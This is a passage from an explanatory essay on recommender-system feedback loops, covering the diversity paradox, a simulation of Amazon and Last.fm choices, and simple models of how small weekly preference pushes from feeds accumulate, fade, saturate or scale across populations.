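Other models describe the feedback loop between a recommender and the data it learns from. People often call the feared result a filter bubble, but researchers define such terms differently and the evidence is mixed (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023, *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*). Part of the confusion comes from the "diversity paradox", in which recommendations seem to make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everyone's consumption on the same items.

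In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of choices, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each choice, a simulated user either picked from a recommender's top 20 items or chose independently. They tested eight recommenders, retrained each one monthly, and varied the share of choices made from recommendations from 0% to 100%. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all consumption is concentrated in a few items.

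At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who had relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon, this individual effect was small, but collective purchases became much more concentrated. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. In a comparison of a handful of products using the same recommender, purchases of coffee, the most popular, were 36% higher at 80% reliance than at 20%, while purchases of the others were up to 86% lower. Collective changes on Last.fm were much smaller.

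Barlacchi and colleagues then followed the simulated users over time and found that each person's consumption became steadily more concentrated at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero. They conclude that the feedback loop erodes individual diversity, but recommendations can't be the whole cause if the same trend appeared without them. When simulated users chose independently, 40% of the items they considered came from their own past favourites and another 40% from the most popular items overall. A person who chooses that way will tend to concentrate on a few items without any algorithm.

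| Model | What the researchers took from data | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Nothing | The three weights |
| Resistance | Surveys showing that some users adapt their behaviour strategically | How much drift users tolerate and how sharply they cut back |
| Discovery | Nothing in the general results | Fixed tastes, the noise and how people learn |
| Narrowing loops | Past purchases and listening, how much each person consumed each day, and how readily they tried new items | How often people follow recommendations and how they choose without them |

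The last model has the most data behind it, but it measures consumption and doesn't show whether anyone came to like coffee more. The same problem affects a rare attempt to measure narrowing on a real platform, an analysis of more than 50,000 Amazon users described in HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI*. The analysis found that "Barrier-to-Exit", a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences within the recommender system, rose over time. The calculation produced a biased sample, so the result may not hold for Amazon customers in general.

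### Adding up small pushes

None of these models establishes how large the long-run effect is, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let x(t) be the total shift in a preference after t weeks, in SD units. Each week a feed adds a push a, and a share δ of the existing shift fades:

x(t+1) = (1 − δ)·x(t) + a

Starting from zero, this gives

x(t) = a·(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ)/δ

which levels off at a/δ, the point where as much fades each week as the feed adds. If nothing fades, the shift is just a·t and never levels off.

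The table's push of 0.02 SD a week and its decay rates are invented. An experiment would need about 39,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting one push of that size.

| Weekly decay | After 7 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 SD | 1.04 SD | 5.20 SD | Never |
| 1% | 0.14 SD | 0.81 SD | 1.85 SD | 2.00 SD |
| 10% | 0.10 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
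| 20% | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |

The rows are hard to tell apart after seven weeks but differ enormously after five years. Gauthier and colleagues measured a 0.12 SD shift on X after about seven weeks, which is compatible with every row. Short experiments can therefore give consistent results without settling the long-run question, unless they also measure how quickly the effect fades.

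When conversations with an AI assistant shifted people's views of social media, about 60% of the shift remained three weeks later, which implies that it faded by roughly 16% a week. At that rate, the invented push would level off at 0.13 SD. But the fading may slow over time, since Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15% of the original effect after 5 to 10 months.

Repeated pushes can add up even if only a small part of each one lasts. Suppose 85% of each push fades at 20% a week and the other 15% never fades. The total is 0.24 SD after one year and about 0.87 SD after five, when nearly all of it comes from the lasting part. If that part instead halves every year, the total never exceeds about 0.31 SD. No study of feeds has measured attitudes for long enough to distinguish between these cases, and the conversation studies mostly tested opinions about policies, which depend on beliefs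 as well as preferences.

The rates probably also differ between kinds of preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identities and values, with values among the more persistent. It doesn't estimate rates, but suppose a value receives a tenth of the weekly push that a want does (0.002 SD) and fades at a tenth of the speed (1% a week rather than 10%). The value eventually shifts by the same 0.20 SD as the want, but it takes about 16 months to get halfway. After seven weeks it has moved by only 0.014 SD, which almost any experiment would miss.

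Three things could keep the total lower than the table suggests. One is saturation, since dose curves in the laboratory flatten and sometimes turn down. If the push shrinks in proportion to how close the shift is to a ceiling M, the shift levels off at

a/(δ + a/M)

A hypothetical ceiling of 0.5 SD lowers the shift from 0.20 to 0.14 SD with 10% decay. With no decay, it lowers the shift after a year from 1.04 to 0.44 SD.

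Competing exposure also lowers the total. If friends, other media and rival advertisers push back by 0.015 SD a week, the net push is only 0.005 SD a week, and with 10% decay the shift levels off at 0.05 SD. If the feed pushes someone in a random direction each week, most of the pushes cancel out, and after a year that person will typically be only about 0.14 SD from where they started, even if none of the effect fades.

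Changes in what people follow work in the opposite direction. Suppose the shift has levelled off at 0.20 SD when the user turns the algorithm off. If all the pushes stop, 43% of the shift remains after eight weeks. But if the user followed new accounts while the algorithm was on, as some people did on X, and those accounts still supply 0.015 SD of the weekly push, 86% remains after eight weeks and the shift eventually settles at 0.15 SD. A researcher might conclude that the preference had become permanent, even though it would still fade at 10% a week if the user unfollowed the accounts.

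A recommender that responds to the user can slow the fading in a similar way. If each unit of shift leads the recommender to add an extra push of g, the shift levels off at

a/(δ − g)

With a decay rate δ of 10% and an invented reinforcement rate g of 0.05, the limit doubles to 0.40 SD. The shift keeps growing until saturation sets in only if g is at least as large as δ, meaning that the recommender reinforces a change at least as fast as the person reverts. In the YouTube experiment, bots that only followed recommendations saw less partisan content than the real users did, which is evidence against a large g on YouTube.

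### Small shifts across many people

Russell's argument is also about scale. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* quotes him as writing that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. An effect too small to matter to any one person can still matter across a population that large.

Suppose that 100 million people hold views on a policy that follow a bell curve, with exactly half in favour, and that a feed moves everyone by 0.05 SD in the same direction. (These numbers are invented.) A random person affected by the feed would have a 51.4% chance of being more favourable than a random unaffected person, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect. Hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves. But support would rise from 50% to 52%, a gain of two million people, which is enough to change the result of a close referendum but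 not of one already heading for 60% to 40%.

The proportional change is larger at the extremes. If 1,350 people in every million start out more than three standard deviations above the average, the same shift raises that number to about 1,590, an 18% increase. This assumes that people with extreme views move as much as everyone else, which nobody has established.

Scale matters in this way only if the pushes are in the same direction. A personalized feed may push different people in different directions, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite earlier modelling in which every individual's opinion shifts while the distribution of opinions across the population stays the same. Product recommendations are more likely to share a direction, because most recommenders favour already popular items to some degree. How strongly they do so varies. In the Amazon simulation, one recommender concentrated demand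 almost entirely on the most popular products, while another also increased purchases of niche ones.

The same average change can also be distributed differently across people. An average shift of 0.05 SD could mean that everyone moved by 0.05 SD, or that one person in twenty moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move. In the invented referendum, the two cases raise support by similar amounts, 2.0 and 1.7 percentage points. But the effect on the people who moved by a full standard deviation would be large, and most feed experiments are too small to identify them.
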